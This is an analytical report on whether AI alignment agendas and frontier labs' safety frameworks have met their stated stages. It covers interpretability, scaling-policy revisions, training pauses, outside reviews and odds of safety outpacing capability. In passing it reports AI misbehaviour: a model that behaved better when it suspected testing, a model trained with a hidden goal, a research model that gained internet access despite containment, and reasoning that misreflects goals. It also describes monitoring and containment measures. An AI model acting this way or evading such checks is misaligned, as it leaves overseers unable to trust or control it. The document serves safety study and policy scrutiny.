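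Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Five of Kahn's sources said the shortages got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the shortages had existed from the start. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's request for comment. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, replied publicly to Leike and described a different approach to safety, which relied more on testing the models then in development.

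The team published a substantial result for its first step in December 2023. It trained GPT-4 on labels produced by a much weaker model, roughly as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 then performed at about the level of GPT-3.5, which was better than the weaker model but well below GPT-4's full ability.

As with the 1976 fusion plan, the resources never arrived, so we can learn little from the outcome about whether four years was realistic. But OpenAI controlled its own budget, whereas the fusion planners depended on Congress. The pledge had no yearly amounts, so the team could never point to a date on which the company had broken it. The four years run until July 2027, and other groups are still working on the problem, including Anthropic, which Leike joined to continue the work.

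### Theory against a deadline

MIRI, a nonprofit founded in 2000, was working on alignment long before the AI companies were. MIRI (2017) planned backward from a good long-run future, much as ERDA's planners had worked backward from a finished power plant. In MIRI's plan, humanity would need time to decide what it wanted, so somebody first had to end the period in which AI might cause a sudden catastrophe. MIRI thought this would take a powerful new technology, and that the most likely way to get one in time was an early AGI limited to a few engineering tasks. To align even that system, its developers would need a long enough lead to spend time on safety, and they would need to understand thoroughly how the system solved problems. That understanding would depend on steering the field toward AI designs that people can understand.

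MIRI aimed its own research at this earliest step. It had been developing *agent foundations*, a mathematical theory of reasoning and decision-making for systems that are part of the world they reason about. In 2017 it added a more practical search for an alternative to gradient descent, the method developers use to train modern AI by adjusting a network's internal numbers a little at a time.

Three years later MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the newer project had "largely failed". He didn't know whether the researchers had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was flawed. MIRI gave up on the project partly because slow progress would be useless if AGI arrived first.

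Lack of money doesn't explain the failure. MIRI spent about $1.9 million in 2017 and just over $7.4 million in 2020, though some of the increase paid for moving staff during the pandemic. Because MIRI kept most of this research private, outsiders can't tell which of Soares's explanations is right.

A good gate should stop a project that is too slow to matter. But MIRI hadn't announced in advance what rate of progress would justify continuing, so it stopped the project on a judgement made at the time, not because the project had failed a preset test. Meanwhile, companies kept building more capable systems with gradient descent. The chance to steer the first AGI toward a different foundation has probably gone.

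In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities. MIRI (2024) explained that it had become less hopeful that a technical solution would come in time, while policymakers and the public had taken the risk of extinction more seriously than it expected. By the end of 2024, MIRI considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier AI research.

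Not everyone accepted the reasoning. Lisa Thiergart of MIRI argued in a footnote to the strategy update that research remained MIRI's greater strength. A reader objected that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, and that conceptual breakthroughs such as special relativity often look sudden from outside. The reader is right that the failure proves little, but this gives no reason to expect a breakthrough before AGI. MIRI still does some technical research, which Duleba (2026), in *Gretta Duleba's Shortform*, called a much smaller part of the organisation's work than it used to be.

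John Wentworth, an independent researcher, thought MIRI had been asking slightly the wrong questions. In *The Plan* (December 2021), he proposed studying agency in bacteria and markets as well as in AI, and only then building an AI that learns human values and pursues them. He listed the remaining steps as "…" and "profit!", so he wasn't treating it as a complete roadmap.

Most of his work concerns *natural abstraction*, the idea that some ways of summarising the world are right for any mind. In a box of gas, for example, collisions between molecules rapidly magnify any uncertainty about their motion, and soon only a few quantities, such as the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume, help predict the gas. An alien or a superintelligence would have to summarise it in the same way. If human values, or the idea of helping someone, are natural in this sense, researchers might be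 able to find them inside a trained network and make them the AI's goal.

Wentworth attached dates and odds to his expectations, which makes his agenda the easiest of the theoretical ones to score:

| Forecast | Made | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions, ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022 | 2021 | Attempts in a simple simulated world basically failed; a limited version worked on a small image network |
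| The field agrees on its questions and tools in about five years | 2021 | It has not; Wentworth had largely given up hope of this by the end of 2024 |
| A 40 percent chance that, within one or two years, the field mainly works on decoding the internal language of neural networks | 2022 | It did not |
| Better than even odds that the plan works before AGI kills everyone | 2021 | Undecided; he put the chance of a good outcome below 50 percent in 2024 |

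He was optimistic for a while. In a 2022 update to *The Plan*, he wrote that theory had progressed considerably faster than expected and practice slightly slower, and he admitted that this combination can be a sign that theory is losing touch with reality. His private estimate had been eight years, with three for the core concepts and five for making them work in practice.

The main theoretical result, on *natural latents*, came in 2023. A natural latent is a summary that can be worked out from any of several separate parts of a system. Once you know it, learning about one part doesn't help you predict the others. Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell then spent three or four months trying to build an image editor on this idea. The editor didn't work well, and they learned so little from the failure that they called the project a major mistake.

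Wentworth also changed the second stage. Since 2022 he has wanted to find out which goals a network can naturally represent before choosing one, and he is seriously considering starting with *corrigibility*, a willingness to accept correction. By the 2023 version of *The Plan*, the first stage was to understand abstraction well enough for reliable interpretability, and the second was to look through an AI's concepts for a good target. He made these changes in public before he had any result to protect, so the redefinition was honest.

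His plan includes a condition for ending theory work, which MIRI's lacked. If AGI seemed only 18 to 24 months away, he would stop developing theory and build something from the best understanding available. It is hard to know when that time has come. At the end of 2024, he thought AI capable of improving itself was either two to three years away or about ten, depending on how a new type of model turned out.

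The 2025 update to *The Plan* describes natural latents as a foothold and says that nobody yet knows what the next one will look like. One reader thought the theory was too general for the few examples it rests on, and that progress was too slow for Wentworth's own timetable. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the field has one to ten full-time researchers. Duleba joined it in January 2026 and found that Wentworth had never written down much of the background she needed.

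### Safeguarded AI

ARIA, a British agency that funds high-risk research, put £59 million into a programme that aimed for mathematical guarantees. Under the approach of the programme's director, David Dalrymple, an AI system that proposed a way to balance a power grid would also have to prove that its proposal keeps the grid within agreed safety limits, according to a mathematical model of the grid. A small, trusted program would check the proof, which is much easier than finding one.

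The work had three technical areas. In the first, researchers would create the languages and tools for writing models, safety requirements and proofs. In the second, they would train AI systems to use those tools. In the third, they would try the approach on practical problems such as energy networks. Teams could start on all three at once, but a full demonstration needed working tools and an AI system that could use them.

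In 2025 ARIA dropped its plan to fund a new organisation for the second area and broadened the first. It reasoned that frontier models were improving so quickly that training specialised ones was no longer the best use of the money. This is plausible, since general-purpose models have become very good at mathematical proof. If ARIA was right, this was a bypassed milestone and good news, because the planners got through a stage with almost no work of their own.

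The plan's biggest difficulty remains despite the change. A proof about a model of the grid protects the real grid only if the model is accurate. Engineers have good equations for electricity, but nobody has comparable ones for how a chatbot affects its users.

### Interpretability

Wentworth's plan, OpenAI's second step and many other agendas depend on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. Researchers can read every number in a network, but they don't know what the numbers represent. In the most ambitious form of *mechanistic* interpretability, researchers aimed to explain the entire computation, as an engineer might reconstruct a program from its machine code. This would let them look for deception directly, without trusting a model's answers.

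Researchers would have to identify the concepts a network uses, trace how those concepts affect one another, check that the explanation accounts for what the model does, and repeat this for a full-size model. Even the first task is hard, because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, and a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

From 2023 the main tool was the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the first network's activity at some point, *x*, as a weighted sum:

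*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each *d* is a pattern that might correspond to a concept, and each *f* measures how active that pattern is. Researchers train the autoencoder to reproduce *x* accurately while keeping nearly all the *f* values at zero. If it works, they can describe complicated activity as a short list of recognisable *features*.

In May 2024 Anthropic extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, using dictionaries of up to 34 million features. When researchers turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude mentioned the bridge in nearly everything it wrote. This was substantial progress on the first task, but the dictionaries left a lot out. A month later OpenAI researchers, some of them from the former Superalignment team, replaced part of GPT-4's activity with a reconstruction from 16 million features. The model then performed about as well as one trained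 with a tenth of the computing power. What the reconstruction missed could include features involved in rare, dangerous behaviour.

Tracing the interactions was harder still. In March 2025 Anthropic showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku often picks the rhyming word for the second line of a couplet before it begins that line. But the researchers said their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In a 2025 review, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organisations concluded that the methods needed conceptual and practical improvements before they could deliver most of the hoped-for benefits.

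In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He was fairly confident of getting something like a brain scan for AI within five to ten years, but worried that extremely powerful systems could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

Google DeepMind's team was already changing direction. In March 2025 it reported that sparse autoencoders did worse at recognising harmful requests than a much simpler method, the *linear probe*, which is a classifier that researchers train on a network's activity to detect one chosen thing. To that extent the millions of features were a hollow milestone, because researchers had found them without getting the better safety tools that were supposed to follow.

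Neel Nanda, who leads the team, explained the new approach in a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He said researchers should pick an important safety problem in today's models, choose a *proxy task* to measure progress on it, and use whatever method works best. In one of his examples, from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often said during safety tests that it was probably being tested, which made its good behaviour hard to interpret. Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that suspicion, and the model misbehaved somewhat more. They learned something useful about the tests without explaining the rest of the network.

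Anthropic followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey announced that the company's interpretability team would prioritise safety work that would be useful within 18 months over a complete account of a model's mechanisms, which had proved difficult to produce. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text have been more successful, and Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on them. Lindsey's team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a main defence.

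### Failure or sound revision?

The move away from full explanation is probably a sound revision. Two rival companies reached similar conclusions after years of trying, and both had already published results showing the limits of their methods. Nobody had promised a full explanation by a particular date, so the companies weren't escaping a deadline. Proxy tasks are also easier for outsiders to score than "understanding".

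Amodei's target differs because it never required a full explanation. Anthropic will probably miss it if "by 2027" meant the start of that year, since Lindsey's team does not yet trust its text-translation tools as a main defence. The company has another year if the phrase meant the end of 2027. The wording also leaves open which problems count, what share of them is "most", and how often a reliable tool may be wrong.

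Anthropic has already used a test that could settle some of this. In 2025 it trained a model with a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong. Only the three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded. Repeating the exercise with many hidden problems would give a detection rate, but only for problems that people thought to plant. A capable model that was hiding something of its own accord might be harder to catch.

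Wentworth argues against this whole style of work because improving a measurable proxy for alignment may never lead to alignment itself, just as nobody would reach the Moon by steadily increasing the range of gliders. For example, a tool that translates a model's activity into text can produce output that is fluent, plausible and wrong, and a full explanation was supposed to be the way to check it.

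But Wentworth's own attempt to turn theory into a product produced almost no feedback, while the pragmatic teams get feedback every week. If their tools eventually detect hidden problems that nobody planted, full explanation will turn out to have been a milestone the field could skip, but the field will have abandoned a step it needed if the tools only ever catch the problems they were built for.

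### The informal plan of 2024

Many people in AI safety also worked to a plan that none of them had formally adopted. *Have we already lost?* (2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, reconstructs it as it stood in mid-2024:

- Buy time, mainly by getting AI companies to promise that they would stop if their models became too dangerous.
- Develop AI that is powerful enough to speed up research, and keep it under control with methods that only have to work for systems of that level.
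- Use the AI's labour, in the time bought, to find technical and policy solutions for superintelligence.

The series was written quickly and with hindsight, so it may make the plan look tidier than it was. One commenter thought it described the views of people around Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, rather than those of the whole field. But its author helped write the original proposal for the companies' promises, and so is well placed to judge part of the plan.

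The first stage went badly. The author now thinks that voluntary commitments are unlikely to hold (see the next section). AI also progressed at the fast end of what people had expected, which left less time for a plan that now needed more. The author no longer ruled out nearly full automation of coding by 2028.

The ambitious research that was supposed to be ready for AI systems to take over had not produced major results either. *Have we already lost?* lists as examples mechanistic interpretability, two mathematical programmes and the attempt to build AI scientists with no goals of their own. Safety researchers had also become concentrated at Anthropic, so any mistake the company made would have a larger effect.

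The second stage went better than many people had feared. *Have we already lost?* reports that, as of April 2026, its author had seen no AI systems that had coherent long-term goals of their own or deliberately tried to sabotage a laboratory's work. The written reasoning of at least OpenAI's models was still fairly honest and useful for monitoring. Simple methods developed by trial and error kept working on more capable models, though nobody could guarantee that this would continue.

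The third stage received the least effort, and many people hoped to improvise it when the time came. Success at the second stage could therefore achieve little, since well-behaved AI researchers help only if somebody knows what to ask them to do and can tell whether they have done it.

In a comment on his 2022 update, Wentworth warned against plans that "we" are supposed to follow when no such group is going to follow them. He would count a step as part of a plan only if the planner could do it alone or had good reason to expect others to do it anyway. The people behind the 2024 plan could do the research themselves, but they needed the companies to give them enough time.

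## Have lab safety plans kept to their own stages?

The informal plan of 2024 relied on AI companies to stop if their models became too dangerous, and each company put its own version of that promise in a lab safety plan. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. All three have since revised their plans, and their models have reached levels of ability that were described as distant in the first versions.

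### How the plans work

Under a lab safety plan, a company tests new models against its capability thresholds and holds a model back if it crosses a threshold before the matching safeguards work. Each stage of safeguards therefore has to be ready before the matching stage of capabilities. If a model is ready in May but its safeguards aren't ready until September, the company has to give up four months of sales, and rivals may use that time to get ahead.

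The tests also have to give enough warning. Anthropic's 2023 policy planned for this using *effective compute*, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. The company would test again each time effective compute had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. It would set the warning threshold at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model that fell just short of the threshold at one test could have four times as much effective compute by the next, but it would become dangerous only at about 1.5 times that amount.

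This works only if researchers can predict how abilities grow with compute. A year later, Anthropic admitted that its techniques could not predict this confidently, and that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin, relying instead on observations and rough estimates. The company had also finished a round of tests three days late, and responded by extending the interval between tests from three months to six. It said this would avoid rushed, lower-quality testing, which is reasonable, but the change also allowed models to improve for twice as long before being tested again.

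### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

The first policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic described ASL-2, which covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 in detail. It left ASL-4 for later, but promised to write the tests for ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model, those for ASL-5 before training any ASL-4 model, and so on. This was a sensible way to handle stages that nobody could describe yet, because the company only had to define tests one stage ahead.

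| Promise in 2023 | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| Have ASL-3 safeguards ready for an ASL-3 model | Activated them in May 2025, before it was sure that the model needed them |
| Define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model | Dropped the promise in 2024, named some higher thresholds in March 2025, and left most of the safeguards undefined |
| Define ASL-5 before training an ASL-4 model | Replaced the whole scheme in February 2026 |
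| Pause if the safeguards are not ready | Gave up the unilateral commitment in February 2026 |

Anthropic's use of its ASL-3 standard is the best evidence that these plans can work. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it could not tell whether the model had crossed the threshold for help with weapons, but it activated the ASL-3 safeguards anyway. Anthropic says the policy led it to develop better classifiers and that it implemented the whole standard at reasonable cost.

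This success had two flaws. Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the people it had to stop, but the new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders. Then in August 2026 the company disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on ai.rud.is. The safeguard appeared to be in place throughout, so even a company that passes a gate honestly has to keep checking that its safeguards work.

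The next stage was automated research. From March 2025, one threshold was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, and crossing it would oblige Anthropic to make a positive case that its models' misalignment risks were under control. Anthropic practised this safeguard before it needed to, which is how a staged plan should work. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the models in use that summer and found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that their misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. METR reviewed the report independently.

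By 10 February 2026, however, Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of the policy, which replaced the scheme.

Until then, the policy committed Anthropic "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, as *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) puts it. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It replaces the old commitment with the graded safety goals described earlier and a Risk Report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

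Anthropic gave three reasons. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that risks were low, but passing them did not establish that risks were high either. Governments had not stepped in as it had hoped. Some of the safeguards it had in mind for later levels might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. It cited a RAND report's finding that security good enough to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 so that compliance would be easy, but rejected that as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

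In April Anthropic clarified that its new automated-research threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress, referred to progress in the abilities of AI systems, not in researchers' productivity. In May it revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The latest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July.

### The hold on Claude Mythos Preview

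Anthropic's most prominent act of restraint came between these revisions. In April 2026 it limited its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones. Those organisations were to use it to secure their own software. This gave them about two months before Anthropic launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use on 9 June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

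The danger was real, though its size is debatable. The research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found that the model had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend in its ability to exploit software flaws. It was less clear that the model was much better at finding them.

The sequence probably wasn't a stage in the policy, although it looks like a gate. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists the three dangers Anthropic analysed in its August 2026 Risk Report as misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, which leaves out hacking. The company seems to have made a judgement about the particular model it had. That is an encouraging sign of its priorities, but it is little evidence about whether its thresholds work.

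Chief executive Dario Amodei counts the delay among the company's commercially costly safety measures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that these measures cost the company a lot, but thinks that other legitimate considerations compelled it to act in several of Amodei's examples.

### OpenAI's framework and its pauses

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework began as a draft that rated models' risk from low to critical in four areas: hacking, weapons, persuasion and acting autonomously. The company could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and could keep developing it only if that risk was high or lower. In April 2025 OpenAI simplified the levels to High and Critical, and stopped tracking persuasion under the framework. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

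OpenAI applied its High stage much as Anthropic applied ASL-3. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as High in biology as a precaution, without definite evidence that the model had crossed the threshold. That December, the company began planning as though new models could reach High in cybersecurity too, as Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI*.

OpenAI was less prepared for the Critical level. Its 2025 framework did not specify which safeguards would be enough at that level, and required the company to halt further development until it had done so. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that an unreleased model, Astra, might be at the Critical level for hacking. The company had also just had a security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

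OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Many jobs involving Astra also stayed paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems, but some training continued under the new controls. OpenAI was therefore working out the safeguards for this stage of its safety plan after a model had possibly reached it.

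Here are the main occasions in 2026 when either company held something back:

| Date | Company | What it held back | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June | Anthropic | General release of Claude Mythos Preview | A leap in hacking ability |
| July | OpenAI | Staff access to a model built for long tasks | New kinds of failure during internal use |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Two weeks of training, and its largest run for longer | The Hugging Face incident and Astra's hacking ability |
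| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access |
| From 30 November | Anthropic | Release of its newest frontier model | Safety and security work needed to catch up |

These cases show that frontier companies have sometimes stopped for safety reasons, although every completed stop lasted weeks or a couple of months. They are weaker evidence that capability thresholds trigger stops. Only the August pause was clearly connected to a published threshold, and even in that case an incident had already forced OpenAI to act. In July, the company's tests before internal use had missed the problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that persistence helps a long-horizon model solve hard problems but also gives it more chances to do something nobody wanted.

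The rules were stricter after each pause. From August, automated monitors had to watch all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which the more capable models used tools. OpenAI aimed to alert its staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting a concern, and expected them to pause the activity if they could not rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. The monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covered. The monitors examine a model's written reasoning, among other things, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that this reasoning does not always accurately reflect the model's goals.

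The August changes also added barriers between risky jobs and the internet. About a month later, a research model gained limited internet access anyway. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that frontier training now runs with no live internet access, and that its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also requires a *safety case* (an evidence-based argument that a system is safe) and a review before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release.

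### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind has published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. The framework is built around *Critical Capability Levels*, at which a model could cause severe harm without additional safeguards. Early-warning tests are meant to alert the company before a model reaches one of these levels. The company originally aimed to have the framework fully in place by early 2025.

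In August 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had set off its early warning for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and released the model with extra precautions. So within a few months of each other, all three companies were unsure whether a model had crossed their first serious biological threshold, and all three acted as if it had.

The 2026 version added *Tracked Capability Levels* in some areas. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, welcomes these and a stricter security level, but criticizes the company mainly for still relying on its own judgement, with little outside accountability. The same criticism applies to the frameworks of the company's two rivals.

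### The Seoul deadline

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would each publish a safety framework before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Four more companies joined later.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies with published policies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published within about a week of the summit's opening, so the deadline seems to have prompted them to publish. xAI published only a draft in time. It promised a revised version within three months but took six. Mistral AI, Samsung and Zhipu are among the eight signatories that METR does not list.

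Counting documents makes the result look better than it was, though. METR found conditions for halting development in only eight of the 12 policies, and found none in those of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI. A framework could meet the publication deadline without such a condition, the part most likely to require a sacrifice from the company, so the milestone was at least partly hollow for those four.

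California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require frameworks by law, and some companies have written separate documents to comply. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers released models and, in some cases, models the company uses internally. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin complains that Anthropic's equivalent has no binding provisions on internal use. Such provisions matter more than they did in 2023, because three of the five stops in 2026 concerned models that were in training or being used by staff.

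### What outside reviewers found

If companies judge for themselves whether they have crossed their own thresholds, outsiders need a way to check those judgments. METR has reviewed parts of both of Anthropic's 2026 Risk Reports. Both times it accepted the conclusion but criticised the argument for it.

In its February report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as very low. METR (2026) agreed, but mainly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. METR would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger of AI substantially speeding up research before fully automating it.

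In the August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and examples in the private version made the company's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

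The reviewers found that safety still depended mostly on a lack of capability. That is worrying for a staged plan, because Anthropic needs the safeguards to be ready as capabilities grow. (The next section discusses how likely that is.) The review was fairly light, based only on the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed it. But the company made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

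METR examined automated research in more depth, with access to much more private data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that Anthropic's public version described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. That is 1.5 percent below the threshold, and nobody can measure the speed of AI research that precisely. When the estimate is this close, whoever makes it effectively decides whether the threshold has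 been crossed.

Outsiders can't redo the estimate either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That is a legitimate safety concern as well as a commercial one, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's word about which stage the company has reached.

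Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that they had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies have to choose auditors a month before the standards are due. It is easy to check whether both deadlines are met, but hiring an auditor would be another milestone that means little if the auditor could not see the evidence.

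### Were the thresholds moved or repaired?

Critics say that companies rewrite thresholds when their models get close to them. The timing of several changes supports this criticism. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before activating it, and replaced its policy two weeks after reporting that it had trouble ruling out that a model had reached a threshold. OpenAI announced changes to its framework 11 days after deciding that Astra might be at the Critical level. Calvin cites the 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, which abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop, as one reason he doubts the company.

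The companies reply that they specified the early thresholds badly, and plenty of evidence supports that too. In 2023 language models were mostly chat programs, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that most of its framework dated from a time when many of the dangers were theoretical. Better tests are also slow. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026), a randomised trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory, found that AI help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. The models it tested were more than six months old when the result came out.

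The timing of the changes doesn't show which of these explanations is right, because people usually discover that a threshold is badly worded when they first have to apply it. The direction of the changes is more revealing, since Anthropic has tended to tighten the rules about what it must disclose and loosen those that could make it lose a lead. It has strengthened its reporting, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must now approve the company's choice of outside reviewers. Over the same period it has tested less often, excluded more attackers from its security standard and given up its promise to stop unilaterally.

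Bad wording explains why Anthropic would redefine a threshold, but the company gives a different reason for weakening the consequence of crossing one. It argues that stopping alone would sacrifice too much and might not make the world safer if less careful rivals carried on. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. GovAI thinks being honest about such constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

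GovAI is right that a promise nobody intends to keep gives false comfort. However, ASL-3 suggests that the fear of embarrassment behind these promises was effective when the safeguard was achievable. OpenAI changed its rules in the opposite direction, but only after a model had possibly reached the Critical level, which is the wrong order for a staged plan. Still, its new containment rules are considerably stricter.

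## Does the comparison hold for alignment?

Forecasters predict how a new project will go from the outcomes of similar past projects, which they call a *reference class*. In some respects, fusion, molecular manufacturing, quantum computing and self-driving cars are a fair reference class for alignment. The arithmetic of chained stages is the same in any field, and alignment researchers probably underestimate their own work about as much as other people do. Companies also have the same reasons to name early dates. The biggest difference is that alignment researchers face a deadline they mostly don't set.

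### Two clocks

A fusion reactor is still useful if it arrives ten years late, but safety work may be useless if it arrives after the systems it was meant to make safe. A safety plan's success therefore depends on both when the work is finished and when those systems are built, and both dates are uncertain.

Suppose the safety work has a median duration of four years, and AI dangerous enough to need it has a median arrival time of five. Let both times follow independent lognormal distributions with a spread of 0.5, slightly narrower than in the earlier example of five chained stages. The difference between their logarithms then follows a normal distribution with a spread of √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71, and the chance that safety comes first is:

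Φ(ln(5 / 4) / 0.71) ≈ Φ(0.32) ≈ 62 percent

Here Φ(*z*) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls less than *z* standard deviations above its average. The same formula gives the other cases:

| Median for safety | Median for capability | Safety first, if independent | With correlation 0.5 | With correlation −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 5 years | 62% | 67% | 60% |
| 6 years | 5 years | 40% | 36% | 42% |
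| 6 years | 3 years | 16% | 8% | 21% |

Even if the safety work is planned to finish a year before the capability arrives, it is late almost two times in five. If the work takes 50% longer than planned, a small overrun compared with those of laser ignition or quantum error correction, it will probably be late. If the capability also arrives two years early, the safety work finishes first only about one time in six.

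The two times are unlikely to be independent. AI tools that speed up both kinds of research would create a positive correlation, and so would a chip shortage that slowed both. The gap between the two dates then varies less, so the side with the shorter median time, whether safety or capabilities, becomes more likely to finish first. A company that moves staff or computing power from safety to capabilities creates a negative correlation, which moves the odds closer to even.

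People can also delay the capability date on purpose. In *AI 2040* (2026), Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues describe how the American and Chinese governments could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, which they stress is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the example above, with safety at six years, a ten-year delay would raise the chance that safety comes first from 40 to 90 percent. The other remedies for a late plan have much smaller effects.

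OpenAI's leaders have accepted the principle that capability advances should wait for adequate safeguards. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and for developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each new capability threshold. The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, called this "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". Downes has a point, since a developer could keep going indefinitely as long as somebody judged the safeguards sufficient. But if that judgement were strict, it would tie the date of each advance to the date its safeguards were ready, as a safety plan should.

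A partial stop delays the capability date less than it seems to. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the week after the company restricted work on its unreleased model Astra in August, the computing power that researchers allocated to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by 59 percent. Researchers allocated more to other models, which made up for about 85 percent of the decline. Even a company that stops everything has no control over its rivals.

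### Capabilities that came early

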